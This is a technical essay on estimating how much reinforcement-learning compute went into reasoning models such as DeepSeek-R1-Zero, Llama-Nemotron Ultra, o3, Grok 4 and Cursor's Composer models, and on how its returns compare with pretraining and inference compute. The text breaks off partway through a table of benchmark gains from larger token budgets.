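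No plausible rollout length accounts for the difference. DeepSeek capped rollouts at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 updates and at 65,536 after that. If every rollout had reached its cap, the total would have been 0.21 trillion tokens, a tenth of Epoch's figure. At Epoch's average of 4,000 tokens per rollout, the total is about 21 billion tokens, which would take about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The chip-hours independently rule out the original estimate. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. Running continuously at the 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, they could have performed 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Even at the 8-bit peak that Epoch assumed, the maximum would be 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

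At the 5 to 20% utilisation that Denain and Wu assume, those chip-hours come to between 1.8 × 10²² and 7.2 × 10²² FLOP, still three to eleven times the count from rollouts. The two methods would agree if utilisation was about 2%, or if the average rollout was longer than 4,000 tokens. Utilisation was probably somewhat lower than they assume, and rollouts were probably somewhat longer. The 4,000 comes from the preprint's figure for the first 8,000 updates, and rollouts became much longer when DeepSeek raised the cap. The copy of the model used to measure drift also adds FLOP. R1-Zero probably took around 10²² FLOP, or 0.3% of pretraining, though this estimate could be off by a factor of several.

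Epoch may have misread DeepSeek's term "training batch size." In the revised paper, the batch size of 512 counts rollouts rather than questions. If the earlier work used the term in the same way, its batch size of 1,024 already included the 64 attempts at each question, and Epoch counted them twice. Without the extra factor of 64, Epoch's method gives about 10²² FLOP.

Epoch's dollar estimate was much closer than its compute estimate. It put the cost of R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at around $1 million, or 500,000 chip-hours at $2 an hour, which is five times the real figure. Epoch had assumed far too much computation but also far too high a utilisation, and the errors partly cancelled. It had considered a utilisation as low as 5% for reinforcement learning and rejected it as unrealistic, but based on DeepSeek's numbers, utilisation appears to have been even lower.

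The 10,400 updates took 650 rounds of 8,192 rollouts, or about 18 minutes per round. Epoch notes that DeepSeek served R1 to users at about 50 tokens per second. At that speed, a rollout that reaches the 32,768-token cap takes 11 minutes to generate, however many chips are available. If even a few rollouts in each round reached the cap, many of the 512 chips were probably nearly idle for much of the round.

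R1-Zero's reinforcement learning was around 0.3% of pretraining in FLOP and 3.8% in chip-hours. The released R1 took another 41,000 chip-hours, plus 5,000 to create fine-tuning examples, bringing the total to 5.5% of pretraining's chip-hours. That total may or may not include the fine-tuning itself, which looked negligible next to Epoch's original estimate but no longer does. DeepSeek trained on about 800,000 examples, averaging 5,355 tokens, two or three times. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, this is 2 to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, perhaps a quarter as much as R1-Zero's reinforcement learning.

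### Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Phi-4-reasoning

Nvidia disclosed chip-hours for Llama-Nemotron Ultra and left the FLOP to others. It built the model from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, fine-tuned it on examples from R1 and other models, and then spent about 140,000 H100-hours on reinforcement learning for scientific reasoning. Epoch AI, in the May 2025 article that discusses OpenAI's o3 chart, assumes 30% utilisation:

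140,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 ≈ 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP

Meta used about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain the original model, so the reinforcement learning adds about 0.4% to that. Epoch took the 30% figure from large pretraining runs and warned that the figure might be different for reinforcement learning.

Nvidia's own speed measurements suggest that it did. Generation took most of the time in each step, and the best rate was "32 tokens/s/GPU/prompt". The unit is ambiguous, but the plausible readings are that each chip produced 32 or 64 tokens per second. At 2 FLOP per token for each of 253 billion parameters, that is 1.6 to 3.2% of the chip's 16-bit peak. Nvidia used each rollout once, so the whole run took about four times as many FLOP as generation alone (8 per parameter per token against 2). Even if the chips had generated at their best speed for the entire run, overall utilisation couldn't have exceeded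 6 to 13%. This limits the total to at most 3 to 7 × 10²² FLOP, which is less than 0.2% of pretraining.

(*Llama-Nemotron* also reports over 90% utilisation of the GPUs. The figure appears in a passage about fitting the model into memory and evidently doesn't mean the share of peak arithmetic speed.)

Either way, the share is well under 1%. The 140,000 hours cover only the main reasoning stage. Nvidia followed it with two much shorter rounds of reinforcement learning, one for following instructions and one for general helpfulness.

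Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, is the smallest case. Epoch AI counts 46,080 rollouts, from 90 updates with 64 problems per update and 8 attempts at each problem. At 10,000 tokens each, that is about 460 million tokens. Epoch multiplies this by 6 FLOP per parameter per token and gets about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Including the compute for generating the rollouts raises the total to about 5 × 10¹⁹, which is still below 10²⁰ and less than 0.01% of pretraining compute. The weakest input is the figure of 10,000 tokens, which Epoch took from the visual midpoint of a graph, but the true average would have to be about twice as high to push the total over 10²⁰.

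Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-Nemotron Ultra score well despite little reinforcement learning, partly because their developers first fine-tuned them on reasoning written by other models. Whether the total should include the compute behind those other models is a matter of definition. Epoch AI concludes that a reasoning model's score is weak evidence of how much reinforcement learning went into it. Estimates of the reinforcement learning behind o1 or o3 that are based on these models call for the same caution.

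### Working from a ratio: o3 and Grok 4

OpenAI and xAI have given only comparisons. A comparison can still say something about total training compute. If a model's RL compute is a fraction r of its pretraining compute, and the developer multiplies the RL compute by k without changing the base model, then total training compute rises by a factor of

(1 + k × r) / (1 + r)

o3 used about 10 times as much RL compute as o1. In Ord's example, o1's RL compute is 1% of its pretraining compute, which makes o3's total only 9% larger than o1's. If the share were 10%, o3's total would be 82% larger. Once RL compute equals pretraining compute, a further tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total by 5.5. The tenfold increase alone isn't enough to determine which of these cases describes o3.

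Turning the ratio into FLOP requires a guess at o1's RL compute, and three defensible guesses lead to very different answers:

| Assumption about o1's RL compute | o1 (FLOP) | o3 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of GPT-4o's estimated pretraining | 4 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| equal to Epoch AI's original estimate for R1 | 6 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| equal to R1-Zero's after DeepSeek's disclosure | about 10²² | about 10²³ |

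Epoch AI used R1 as a baseline because it scored about as well as o1, but acknowledged that o1 was probably larger and that the two companies' methods might differ in efficiency. Epoch also argued that o1 and o3 were probably not many orders of magnitude below the largest training runs, on the grounds that two reasoning models, R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra, had already exceeded 10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning. However, R1-Zero's disclosed chip-hours imply a total below 10²³ FLOP at any plausible utilisation, and Nvidia's generation speeds suggest the same for Ultra, so the argument has lost most of its support. Its conclusion may still be right, because OpenAI had far more chips than DeepSeek.

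Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that raising spending on reinforcement learning from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were moving quickly toward hundreds of millions. DeepSeek's later total for R1, $294,000, falls within the lower range. Epoch wasn't sure whether Amodei had any particular model in mind, and he would have had to guess about OpenAI's models.

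OpenAI's chart compares amounts of "train-time compute" without giving any of them in FLOP. It is unclear whether the figures cover generation, updates or both, and whether OpenAI measured them in FLOP or chip-hours. This may not matter for comparing o1 with o3, since an omission common to both models would largely cancel, but it does matter when someone adds the result to a pretraining figure.

Ord suggests that GPT-5 used ten times as much RL compute as o3, based on o3 needing about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on two benchmarks. Because this estimate infers compute from performance, using it to test whether compute predicts performance would be circular.

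When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart comparing the compute used for pretraining with the compute used for reinforcement learning. Ord reproduces the chart, without giving a unit for the bars, and reads the two amounts as about equal for Grok 4. He thinks OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had probably not reached that point by November 2025.

If they show FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ for the whole model splits into 2.5 × 10²⁶ each for pretraining and reinforcement learning, and Grok 4's RL compute alone would be about 12 times GPT-4's total training compute. Ord says that xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs, which allows a rough check. If those were comparable to H100s and reinforcement learning ran at 10% utilisation, 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have taken all of them nearly five months, about the interval between the releases of Grok 3 and Grok 4. At 20% utilisation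 it would have taken ten weeks, which is more plausible, and at 5% it would have taken longer than that interval.

The bars might instead show chip time. If pretraining ran at 25% utilisation and reinforcement learning at 10%, equal chip time would make reinforcement learning 29% of the FLOP, or about 1.4 × 10²⁶. Either reading puts Grok 4's reinforcement learning compute far above any known figure for R1 or Llama-Nemotron. But both numbers should be treated as rough, because the Grok 4 total is an outside estimate and a launch chart is designed to impress.

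### Composer 1.5 and Composer 2.5

In *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026), Cursor became the first developer in this set to claim that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model did. The company says it scaled reinforcement learning "20x further on the same pretrained model" as Composer 1.

Post-training therefore accounts for over half of Composer 1.5's training compute, though Cursor doesn't say how much over half. If post-training compute only just exceeds pretraining compute and is nearly all reinforcement learning, and if "20x further" means 20 times as much in total, then Composer 1's reinforcement learning used about 5% as much compute as pretraining. On these assumptions, total training compute nearly doubled between the two versions, but a measure based on pretraining compute would have shown no change.

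The announcement doesn't name the base model or give absolute figures, so we can infer only so much about scale from the comparison. Exceeding the pretraining compute of a small base model takes far less compute than exceeding that of GPT-4.5. A company that starts from someone else's model also has strong reason to put its own compute into later stages. Composer 1.5 shows that a developer found it worthwhile to use more compute in later training than was used in pretraining, but the absolute amount could be modest.

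Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May. Its announcement, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, attributes 85% of the model's compute to "additional training and RL". The base model is Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If the other 15% is Moonshot's pretraining, Cursor's additions took 5.7 times as much compute as that pretraining.

The 85% includes both reinforcement learning and continued pretraining, which is further training on next-token prediction, in this case mostly on code. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes how the previous version, built from the same base, went through continued pretraining, a short round of fine-tuning, and then reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Cursor's announcement of Composer 2.5 also describes the method used for continued pretraining, but doesn't break down the 85% by stage. If continued pretraining took as much compute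 as Moonshot's original pretraining, it would account for 15 of the 85 points and leave at most 70 for reinforcement learning. If it took three times as much, at most 40 would remain.

An absolute total needs the number of tokens on which Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2.5. Without a confirmed figure, the arithmetic yields only a conversion rate. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token, so every trillion tokens of pretraining costs

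6 × (32 × 10⁹) × 10¹² ≈ 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP

Dividing by 0.15 gives Composer 2.5 a total of about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP per trillion tokens of Kimi's pretraining. For illustration only, if Moonshot had pretrained Kimi on 14.8 trillion tokens, as many as DeepSeek used for V3, the total would be about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly less than GPT-4's.

It is also unclear whether the 85% refers to FLOP or chip time. Cursor didn't pretrain Kimi K2.5, so it probably estimated Moonshot's share from outside, perhaps with the same shortcut. Assuming reinforcement learning ran at lower utilisation than pretraining, the work after Moonshot's took more than 85% of the chip time if the figure refers to FLOP, and less than 85% of the FLOP if it refers to chip time. For example, if that work was all reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation and Moonshot's pretraining ran at 25%, 85% of the chip time would be 69% of the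 FLOP.

Cursor's next model may reverse the trend. The company says it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute, so pretraining will presumably be a larger share of Cursor's own compute. Its statement doesn't include the split between pretraining and later training.

Financial disclosures help less with this question. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and Denain and Wu take a figure of $216 million for R&D compute from its documents. But that total also covers experiments, and we can't tell from it how much went to reinforcement learning.

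### The cases compared

The percentages below compare each amount with the base model's pretraining compute, so 100% means that the two are equal.

| Case | What the figure counts | Relative to pretraining | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | reinforcement learning | 3.8% of chip-hours; roughly 0.2–2% of FLOP | Strong for chip-hours, which DeepSeek published; fair for FLOP, which depend on rollout length or utilisation |
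| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | main reasoning stage of reinforcement learning | under 1% of FLOP, probably under 0.2% | Good: Nvidia published chip-hours, and the conclusion survives any plausible utilisation |
| Phi-4-reasoning | reinforcement learning | under 0.01% of FLOP | Good for the order of magnitude; Epoch AI read the rollout length off a graph |
| o1 | reinforcement learning | about 1% | Weak: Ord's rough figure, with no disclosure behind it |
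| o3 | reinforcement learning | about 10%, if o1's was 1% and the base was the same | Weak: a tenfold ratio from OpenAI, with no absolute amounts |
| Grok 4 | reinforcement learning | about 100% | Weak: a launch chart, in an uncertain unit |
| Composer 1.5 | all post-training | over 100% | Fair: a direct statement from Cursor, without figures or a named base model |
| Composer 2.5 | continued pretraining and reinforcement learning | about 570% | Fair for the combined share; no evidence for reinforcement learning alone |

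## Comparing the returns to reinforcement learning and pretraining compute

The sum of pretraining compute and estimated RL compute is a sound record of how much arithmetic a developer's chips performed. It is a good indicator of capability only if a FLOP of reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as a FLOP of pretraining, and the evidence is against that. The relative value of the two depends on how much of each the model has already had, how good the base model is, and which abilities one tests.

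### Ord's exchange rates

The best-known attempt at a comparison, Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), uses the o1 launch chart. In that chart, a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised AIME accuracy from about 33% to 66%, while the same increase in inference compute raised it from 20% to 80%. Ord treats the RL line as half as steep, so RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude more compute for the same gain. Going from 20% to 80% would then take either 100 times the inference compute or 10,000 times the RL compute.

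He checks this against the later OpenAI chart that includes o3, where accuracy on another version of the AIME rises from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of RL compute. He also compares o1 and o3 at different answer lengths. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* reports an extra order of magnitude of training compute for o3. If his rule is right, this should be worth about as much as half an order of magnitude of inference compute, or roughly 3 times as many tokens, and o3 does match o1's scores at about a third of the cost.

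Comparing RL with pretraining also requires an exchange rate between training and inference compute, which Ord takes from two earlier studies, one of them on board games. Both estimate that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. Getting the same improvement from RL would take about 1,000,000 times more RL compute, since RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference. A hundredfold increase in pretraining compute is roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next.

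Ord thinks such poor returns fit with how little a model can learn from each rollout. A model gets a correction at every token in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it may generate thousands of tokens before getting a single reward for a right or wrong answer. He estimates that reinforcement learning yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. That can't be the whole explanation, because a constant disadvantage would shift the RL line to the right on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. A disadvantage that grows during training could flatten the line, and longer rollouts are one possible cause. If rollout length grows in proportion to the number of updates, compute grows with the square of that number, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many updates.

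### What another tenfold increase costs

Reinforcement learning was still a reasonable investment in 2024 and 2025. RL compute was only about 1% of pretraining compute, so increasing it tenfold barely changed the total. To get the same improvement from inference, OpenAI would have had to pay for about 3 times as many tokens on every user question. But once RL compute equals pretraining compute, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5, and the gain is no larger.

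Ord's ratios also imply a relative value for each additional FLOP, although he doesn't calculate it. Suppose that capability rises with the logarithm of both kinds of compute, and that the two gains simply add:

capability = 3 × log₁₀(pretraining compute) + log₁₀(RL compute) + constant

The 3 is there because two orders of magnitude of pretraining are worth six of reinforcement learning. Under this formula, one more FLOP of reinforcement learning is worth

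pretraining compute / (3 × RL compute)

FLOP of pretraining. The value falls as RL compute grows:

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Growth in total training compute from a further tenfold increase in RL | Value of one more RL FLOP, in pretraining FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.01× | 330 |
| 1% | 1.09× | 33 |
| 10% | 1.8× | 3.3 |
| 100% | 5.5× | 0.33 |
| 1,000% | 9.2× | 0.033 |

An additional FLOP of reinforcement learning (RL) is as valuable as an additional FLOP of pretraining when RL compute is a third of pretraining compute, or a quarter of the total. Below that point the next FLOP is more valuable in RL, and above it in pretraining. If the ratios are right, o1 had far too little RL for its size and Grok 4, at about parity, had too much. The value of an RL FLOP also varies by a factor of 100 between a share of 1% and parity, so a sum of RL and pretraining compute would not be a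 reliable indicator with any fixed weight.

By late 2025, Ord estimated, developers had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million. For Grok 4, he compares this to replacing every GPU in xAI's data center with five data centers of the same size and running them on five years of the world's electricity. In his October essay, he left room for one more cheap tenfold increase after GPT-5, and in the November version of the paper, for one or two.

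### How firm the ratios are

A recalculation supports the figure of 10,000. A straight line through 33% and 66% implies that going from 20% to 80% takes about 4,300 times as much compute. An S-curve with a ceiling of 100% implies about 11,000 times as much, because it flattens toward both ends. For the o3 chart, the same two methods give 7,400 and 4,500. All four estimates are within a factor of three of one another, which is good agreement given that Ord read the data off charts.

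The charts are limited evidence because they come from one developer and use versions of one mathematics contest. The o3 chart also reuses o1's training, so it is only partly a second test. Mathematics is where post-training has helped most, as the leaderboard study by Zhang and colleagues showed, and the exchange rate for broad knowledge could be much worse for reinforcement learning. The RL panel probably also overstates the returns to reinforcement learning, because models tend to write longer answers as training proceeds and some of the improvement may come from inference compute.

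The comparison with pretraining is even less certain. It multiplies a ratio from a mathematics contest by a ratio from other tasks and other kinds of model. Both are ratios of exponents, so small errors in them produce large errors in the compute estimates. If the RL slope were twice as steep, the figure of 10,000 would fall to 100 and the figure of 1,000,000 to 1,000.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, suggests that a slope roughly twice as steep may be possible. In one set of published experiments, a newer reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1, though Epoch AI acknowledges that those experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3. Epoch AI accepts that for tasks a model can solve with more inference compute, extra inference often looks more efficient than extra reinforcement learning.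 It objects that Ord read the slopes from a few points on axes without numbers, and that such slopes often depend on details outsiders can't see. OpenAI's later version of the chart includes relative values, which answers the objection about the axes, but it adds no points.

The reply also gives a reason to expect improvement. OpenAI had little incentive to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a tiny part of the cost of training. Since then, developers have probably found better algorithms and built better and more varied training tasks. This is plausible, but it is an inference about confidential work, and the reply has no newer curve from a leading model to replace OpenAI's. It advises taking the 10,000 "with a grain of salt" but doesn't propose another number.

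Epoch's earlier analysis of GPT-5 contradicts Ord more directly. Epoch claimed that tripling post-training compute had become at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, whereas under Ord's ratios it would be a third as useful. If Epoch is right, the best split gives at least half of all training compute to post-training. An aggregate measure would most need to know the relative usefulness of the two kinds of compute, and Epoch and Ord differ on it by at least a factor of three.

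Since Ord wrote, one more developer, Meta, has published a curve. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) plots the model's success rate on training problems against the number of RL steps on a logarithmic scale and shows roughly straight lines, along with smooth gains on tasks outside the training set. This supports the general shape of OpenAI's curves but can't confirm their slope per FLOP, because the amount of compute per step isn't fixed. Meta penalizes long reasoning during training, and on some tests Muse Spark's answers first grew longer, then became much shorter, then grew again.

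### The sigmoid law

The straight lines on these charts have to bend eventually. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied where they bend. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on RL runs with an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems that have checkable answers. Every 100 updates they measured the model's success rate on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They then fitted the curve

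R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the RL compute used so far, and R₀ is the success rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the success rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the success rate rises.

For example, if B = 1, the model has made 50% of its eventual gain at C_mid. For the same model on the same problems, a tenfold increase in compute then adds 41 percentage points, to reach 91%, and another tenfold increase adds 8, to reach 99%. We can interpret a slope only if we know where on the curve it was measured, and OpenAI's charts don't show that.

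To test the curve, Khatri and colleagues ran their preferred method, ScaleRL, for 100,000 GPU-hours. R1-Zero took about as many chip-hours, but on slower chips and with a much larger model. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of the ScaleRL run, and the later results followed it closely. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, Llama 4 Scout, they fitted the curve to 16,000 hours and checked it at 45,000. They repeated a smaller run three times and estimated the margin of error on the ceiling at about 0.02.

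Unlike the o1 charts, these are proper forecasts, but they extend only two or three times beyond the data, while Ord extrapolates over orders of magnitude. The held-out problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, so accurate predictions on them don't guarantee accurate predictions on other tasks, though scores on the 2024 AIME also rose steadily.

The ceiling depended on details of the method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Allowing longer rollouts slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, as did updating on more problems at a time. Other choices mostly changed how fast a run approached its ceiling. Some methods that did better at a small scale did worse at a large one, so a developer who compares methods too early may pick the wrong one. A larger base model helped most clearly. Scout had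 a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and surpassed that model's performance with a sixth as much RL compute.

B, the steepness of the curve, varies so much that it is hard to give a single slope for reinforcement learning. In runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, ScaleRL had a B of about 2, so it went from 10% to 90% of its eventual gain with nine times the compute. An S-curve that runs from zero to 100% and needs 10,000 times the compute to go from 20% to 80%, as in Ord's rule, has a B of only about 0.3. The comparison is loose, because the models and tests differ and OpenAI may have changed its data and methods between o1 and o3. But it suggests that a single run on a fixed set of problems may rise quickly and then flatten, while a developer who keeps adding new problems and raising the ceiling could get slower gains that last much longer.

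Fitting a curve early in a run doesn't show which of these is happening. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model, for 200 steps and fitted both the sigmoid and a straight line to its scores. The two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. They then continued training to step 350, using almost twice the compute. The version trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the version trained on mathematics and code began to level off on several tests, and the straight line overestimated its later scores. Predictions were less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics. If doubling the compute is enough to separate the curves, a good early fit is far from enough to support a forecast over several orders of magnitude.

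### A joint law for both kinds of compute

The sigmoid describes one base model at a time. To compare reinforcement learning with pretraining, an experiment has to vary both. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, went part of the way by applying reinforcement learning to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They modeled the share of mathematics problems that a model gets wrong as

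log(error) = −k(N) × log(C) + E(N)

where C is RL compute, N is the number of parameters and k is the rate of learning. If k were 0.1, ten times the RL compute would cut errors by about 21%.

Larger models had a higher k, so the same proportional increase in RL compute removed a larger share of their errors. This advantage leveled off above 32 billion parameters. At equal compute, the 72-billion-parameter model trailed the 32-billion-parameter one at first, because each update to the larger model takes more compute and so it received fewer updates. The return on RL compute thus depends on the model that pretraining produced. But Tan's team used each model as Alibaba had released it, so they couldn't test the effect of doing less pretraining and more reinforcement learning.

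That experiment is far too expensive at the scale of a leading language model, so Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran it on small chess models in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next move in human games from the site Lichess. They then fine-tuned the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move, and used reinforcement learning to train them on puzzles. The reward was 1 if every move was correct and 0 otherwise. For four of the sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, they started reinforcement learning from models with different amounts of pretraining. In all, they tried 36 combinations of pretraining and RL compute.

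Most runs ended before their curves flattened, so Shen and colleagues couldn't estimate the ceilings of the sigmoid reliably. They used a straight line in the logarithm of RL compute, which approximates the middle of the sigmoid, and looked for properties of the pretrained model that predict its height and slope:

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C_RL / C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and T the number of pretraining tokens. C_ref is a reference amount of RL compute, set at 10²⁰ FLOP. The function f gives the score at that reference amount, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

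Pretraining appears in both terms. Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after reinforcement learning, and the ranking by loss matched the ranking by score almost perfectly when RL compute was large (an absolute rank correlation of 0.99). Models pretrained on more tokens had steeper RL lines, with a correlation of 0.84, while the number of parameters had a weaker effect on the slope. So even the logarithms of pretraining and RL compute don't simply add. Extra pretraining improves the model and also makes later reinforcement learning more productive, and adding pretraining FLOP to RL FLOP misses the second effect.

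In the experiments, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning also depended on the budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, it rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. With little pretraining, the model solved too few puzzles to give reinforcement learning much to reward, while at large budgets further pretraining did little for such a small model. When the team also used its fitted law to choose the model size, the best share rose more gently, from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million.

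That is close to the 25% implied by Ord's ratios, but I would not read much into a match between a result from chess puzzles and a chain of estimates about language models. Still, both calculations are evidence against treating reinforcement learning as a negligible extra and against devoting nearly all compute to it.

The law failed where strong models had nearly mastered the easy puzzles, because their curves were already flattening. The extrapolation stops at 10²¹ FLOP, about a twenty-thousandth of GPT-4's estimated training compute. To test the law outside chess, the team pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model mainly on mathematical text and saved 14 versions of it, with 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of pretraining. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the versions with more pretraining again scored higher and improved faster. This supports the form of the law for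 language, but the test used only one model size, so it doesn't show how best to split compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning for a large language model.

### Whether reinforcement learning sharpens or extends a model

The chess results changed when Shen and colleagues gave each model 16 attempts at a puzzle and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Reinforcement learning steadily raised the success rate on a single attempt, but with 16 attempts the larger models' scores stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. By this measure, extra pretraining was often the better use of compute.

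Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. It is central to a dispute over whether reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce occasionally, or enables it to solve problems it could not solve before.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that RL sharpens abilities a model already has. It compares models before and after RL training on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The starting models were base models for mathematics and models with some fine-tuning for coding and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base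 model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts.

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's average score on one attempt while lowering its pass@256, the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems on one attempt. Its pass@256 is more than 99%. If reinforcement learning raises its chance on one problem to 90% and lowers its chance on the other to zero, its average on one attempt rises to 45%, but its pass@256 falls to 50%.

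With enough attempts, a model may guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of the base model's 25 such problems and 23 of the RL-trained model's 25. Coding tests, which are very hard to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern. They conclude that the base model limits what current reinforcement learning can achieve, and that training on a stronger model's answers can exceed that limit.

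Later results don't support such a general limit. Cheng and colleagues also found that coverage at 1,024 attempts usually fell on mathematics, but on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, mathematics training raised it from 34% to 51%. Adding code to the training data reversed the direction of the change on a set of programming problems. They also found that the RL-trained model used fewer strategies per question, but that 12.7% of its answers used one that didn't appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Those strategies weren't necessarily new, since a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time.

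Researchers can examine the chess models more closely because they can calculate the probability of every legal move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely. These opposing effects help explain why pass@16 barely changed.

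*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* is sometimes the kind of result that people cite for extension.

This 2026 paper reports that pass@1 and pass@256 both rose across three families of base models. The model first gets a teacher's guidance on problems at or beyond the limit of its ability, and reinforcement learning then consolidates what it has learned. Some of the new ability may therefore come from the teacher, which fits Yue's view that a weaker model can gain abilities by learning from a stronger one.

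Part of the disagreement is about words. Raising a solution's frequency from one attempt in a thousand to one in two is sharpening, because the model could already produce the solution, but someone who takes the model's first answer has gained a new ability. Yue and colleagues point out that with an astronomically large number of attempts even random tokens would include a correct solution, so a claim about a model's limit means little unless it states k, the number of attempts. The rest is about scale. Their experiments used open models and short tasks, and they suggest that larger-scale training and multi-step work with tools might overcome the limit. Epoch AI believes that reinforcement learning has already made some long tasks possible that earlier models couldn't complete with any amount of inference compute, though its reply doesn't include a pass@k test of this.

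If reinforcement learning mainly sharpens abilities the base model already has, pretraining compute still indicates the range of problems a model can solve, and RL compute indicates how reliably it solves them. Adding the two would then overstate the range. RL compute would mostly reduce the inference needed. In the example above, the base model would need about 114 attempts, and a way to recognize the correct one, to match the trained model's 90% on the first problem. If reinforcement learning extends the range, a pretraining figure leaves out abilities that could not practically be found by sampling from the base model, and RL compute has to count toward the model's potential as well. How much it counts would still depend on the base model and the training tasks.

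The choice matters most when assessing what a determined user could get from a model with a thousand attempts and an automatic checker. A high score on one attempt can overstate or understate what that user could get, and a pass@k test at a realistic k is more useful than any conversion between pretraining and reinforcement learning FLOP.

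## Accounting for compute spent when the model answers

Inference compute depends on how many times a model attempts a problem and how much it writes in each attempt. A thousand attempts take about a thousand times as much compute as one, and a reasoning model may write anywhere from a few hundred to a few hundred thousand tokens before it answers. The o1 charts showed that the same trained model can score very differently depending on inference compute, so a ranking of models means little if their inference budgets differed.

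### One model, many scores

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests leading models, has measured how much the token budget affects benchmark results. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. When a run grew too long for the model to read at once, the software replaced the older part with a summary and let the model continue. The model could also submit up to 999 answers.

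For each run, they recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first reached its best score. The score at a given budget is the average credit that the runs had earned by then. Suppose a model makes five runs at one problem and three succeed, after 200,000, 900,000 and 6 million tokens. Its score is 20% at a budget of 500,000 tokens, 40% at 1 million and 60% at 10 million. (A curve built this way can't fall, because a run keeps the credit for a right answer even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one.)

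| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
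| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

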